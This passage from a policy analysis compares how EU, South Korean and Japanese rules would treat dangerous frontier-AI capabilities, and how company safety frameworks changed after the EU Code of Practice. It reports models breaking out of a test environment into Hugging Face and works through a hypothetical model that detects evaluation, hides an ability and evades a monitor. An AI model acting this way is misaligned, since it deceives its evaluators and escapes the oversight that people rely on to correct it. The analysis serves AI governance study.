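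Under the Korean wording, the developer must connect the flaws to harm to people, which is easy for hospital software and harder for software that handles shopping or games. A company might also argue that the model does more good than harm, since owners can repair the flaws it finds. That argument should probably fail, because the draft Notice defines risk by the possibility and severity of harm and does not provide for subtracting benefits. But the developer still makes the first judgement on whether Article 32 applies to its system.

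Japan's guidance names this danger precisely, through the Hiroshima Code's item on offensive cyber capabilities. But that item allows for defensive uses, so a developer could cite it to justify doing nothing. If J-AISI asked for access to evaluate the model, the duty to cooperate under Japan's AI Act would arguably apply, but the developer could not be fined for refusing.

### A model that evades oversight in testing

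In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face on their own initiative, outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高雅, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

A less dramatic case is more useful for comparing the rules. Suppose a model running on an isolated computer detects that testers are watching it, hides one of its abilities and evades a monitoring program, but harms nobody outside the company.

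The EU Code's definition of loss of control lists deception as a possible cause. The glossary defines deception to include a model detecting that it is being evaluated and deliberately performing worse, or otherwise undermining oversight. A signatory therefore has to take such behaviour into account when it assesses loss of control.

A developer that finds its model hid one skill also has to reconsider its other tests, because the model may have hidden another. A reassuring result on biological weapons from the same round of tests becomes less reliable. Signatories must use techniques that reduce the chance of a model deceiving its evaluators, and their safety margin must allow for tests that underestimated a model's abilities.

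Even so, a signatory might finish the assessment and change nothing. OpenAI's first loss-of-control tier includes deceptive behaviour in narrow scenarios where the prompts push the model towards it. The second tier requires that the model can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. A model that evaded one monitor once would probably stay in the first tier. OpenAI also describes most of these tiers as exploratory, so the boundary may move. The Code still requires tiers for loss of control, although measurable tiers are harder to write for it than for any other named danger.

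A South Korean developer could most easily stop at this point. The model has not threatened anyone's life, body or rights, and the developer may regard the episode as a defect in an unfinished product. Under the ministry's guidelines, developers should monitor for early warning signs, but the guidelines are not binding. The break-in at Hugging Face would be different because it put another company's property and data at risk. Article 32 therefore covers evasion much better after the model has escaped than while testers can still study it safely.

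Japan's guidelines for business ask companies to make sure humans can control AI as necessary. A cautious developer would treat the test result as a failure to meet that aim, but a less cautious one could argue that its staff were in control because they noticed the evasion. Neither the Hiroshima Code nor J-AISI's guides would settle which interpretation is right.

### What companies changed in their frameworks

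Frontier companies publish safety frameworks, which describe the risks they test for and what they will do about them. After July 2025, these frameworks moved towards the EU's four risks, as we would expect if naming a risk affects conduct. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* reports that when the Code appeared, no company's framework dealt comprehensively with all four. Anthropic's main policy lacked full risk management for cyber offence and left out manipulation, while Meta's framework omitted loss of control.

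OpenAI's framework of May 2026 covers all four of the EU's risks, and its definitions of CBRN risk and cyber offence match the Code almost word for word. In December 2025, xAI, which develops the Grok models, divided its risks into malicious use and loss of control (xAI 2025). Its new version of 30 June 2026 uses the EU's four risks and credits the Code in a footnote (xAI 2026). Anthropic's compliance framework covered cyber offence, CBRN threats, and sabotage and loss of control when it was announced in December 2025, and by July 2026 it also covered harmful manipulation.

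California's frontier AI law has also required such frameworks since January 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with CBRN weapons, certain cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control. A company complying with that law would have written about all three dangers even if the EU had never published a list. OpenAI's definition of loss of control takes "direct, modify, or shut down" from the EU's Code and a list of crimes from California's law.

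Manipulation is a better test of the EU's influence because the Californian definition does not include it. The frameworks of OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic now include manipulation. Google DeepMind added it in September 2025, two months after the Code came out, along with the risk of models resisting shutdown, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The EU's list therefore probably changed what companies write about, but the clearest evidence is for manipulation, the one named risk that is not among the three dangers.

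Anthropic keeps a voluntary policy alongside its compliance framework. The voluntary policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not for cyber offence or manipulation, although Anthropic says it studies cybersecurity and election integrity separately. The framework it published for regulators lists more risks, which suggests that the legal texts led Anthropic to add some.

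How much they added is less clear. In December 2025, xAI named the benchmarks it used and gave two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. The June 2026 version has no such numbers and names no benchmarks. It refers to "risk tiers" without describing any, and harmful manipulation is the only one of the four risks without a section of its own. The steps for analysing a risk follow the Code closely, but the paragraph that calls loss-of-control scenarios "speculative" is the same as before. A reader can tell less from the new document about what would stop a release than from the old one. (The Code allows companies to publish a summary while the AI Office sees the full text, so the numbers may still exist.)

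OpenAI's public framework has a similar gap. It has no tiers for manipulation, which the company thinks is easier to deal with by monitoring a model after release. The Code requires tiers for every named risk, even if OpenAI is right about manipulation.

Companies also influenced regulators. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, describes company frameworks as a foundation for regulation, including in the EU. The Code therefore resembles the frameworks partly because its drafters built on what companies already did. The wording is also easy to copy. METR's template describes the four named risks as "always selected", and a lawyer could add this to a company's framework without anyone running a new test. METR does not believe that its example reduces risks to acceptable levels.

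The timing suggests that enforcement mattered too. OpenAI and xAI published their versions in the ten weeks before the Commission's powers took effect. The AI Office then sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Hiroshima Code had named offensive cyber capabilities since October 2023, but almost two years later AI Frontiers still found Anthropic's policy incomplete on that subject. That is only one company, but it is a reason to doubt that naming dangers in voluntary guidance, as Japan does, would have had the same effect.

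The forecasts signatories must make could eventually be better evidence than the frameworks. If a company predicted that its models would pass a tier within a year, officials could check whether the safeguards were ready in time. The Code calls for signatories to use monitoring after release to improve these forecasts. Such monitoring was on the agenda when the signatories' taskforce met on 17 July 2026. *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, an account by the civil-society project CADE, reports that the AI Office explained how data on real-world use could help companies assess systemic risks.

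The taskforce also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company change its safety approach because a competitor has released a more capable and possibly unsafe model. The AI Office wants companies to use them only in exceptional circumstances. These clauses could undo much of the benefit of naming a risk, since a developer might complete every step, find the risk unacceptable and still release the model because a rival had done so. The discussion suggests that companies and officials are working out how to apply the steps, but CADE reports no decision and no case in which the steps delayed a model.

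None of this shows that naming a danger makes a model safer. A framework describes what a company intends to do, and it can improve while the testing stays the same. There is also no good comparison between the three regimes, because the largest developers sell the same models in all of them. South Korea and Japan may already benefit from tests that a company runs for the EU, but they would get no such benefit from a domestic developer that never enters the EU market.

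### The case for a list and the case for general words

A list of named dangers gives a developer a clear starting point. A company with no weapons expert learns from the Code that it needs one, which it might not infer from the phrase "risks to life". A list also makes it easier to compare companies, for example by checking OpenAI's and xAI's frameworks and seeing that one describes CBRN tiers and the other does not. It makes omissions visible too, so an official does not have to prove that a developer should have covered a missing danger.

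The best reply is that companies will work on the listed dangers and neglect the rest. For example, the drafters removed automated AI research from the EU's list, and a developer that relied only on the four risks still named there might have missed it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind used their own judgement and covered it anyway. When Anthropic called for new regulation in June 2026, it included AI that automates its own research and development among four catastrophic risks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a section on machine-learning research and misalignment.

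Supporters of general wording can argue that a law protecting life, safety and rights covers a new kind of weapon as soon as someone thinks of it, while the EU might take two years to revise its list. They can also argue that legislators are poor at predicting technology, and that a law naming known dangers can look complete when it isn't.

South Korea's general wording describes harm to people, so it extends easily to a new weapon but poorly to a model that hides its abilities or speeds up AI research, however dangerous such a model might become. It also leaves the developer to decide whether a new danger is covered, and the developer has a commercial reason to read the wording narrowly. The ministry may discover that it disagrees with the developer's reading only after the model is on the market.

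The Code combines a short list with an open category, which addresses most of the objections to lists. A signatory must consider dangers beyond the four listed, and some of its testing must look for behaviour that nobody expected. The extra work is modest, because a company can deal quickly with a named risk that its model clearly does not pose. The open category is weaker than the list, since the developer can still decide that a new danger is not systemic. However, South Korea's general wording leaves at least as much to the developer's judgment and has no accompanying list.

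The three cases also suggest that naming a danger helps most with loss of control, so a regulator that could name only one of the three dangers would have a good case for choosing it. General wording works reasonably well for the biological weapon once somebody has run the test, and a list is useful mainly because it makes the developer run it. For the model that evades oversight, general wording can fail even after the test, because the developer can have the result and still have no harm to report. South Korea's ministry could name loss of control in its Notice by listing evasion of oversight as one example of a risk, while leaving the general definition as it is.
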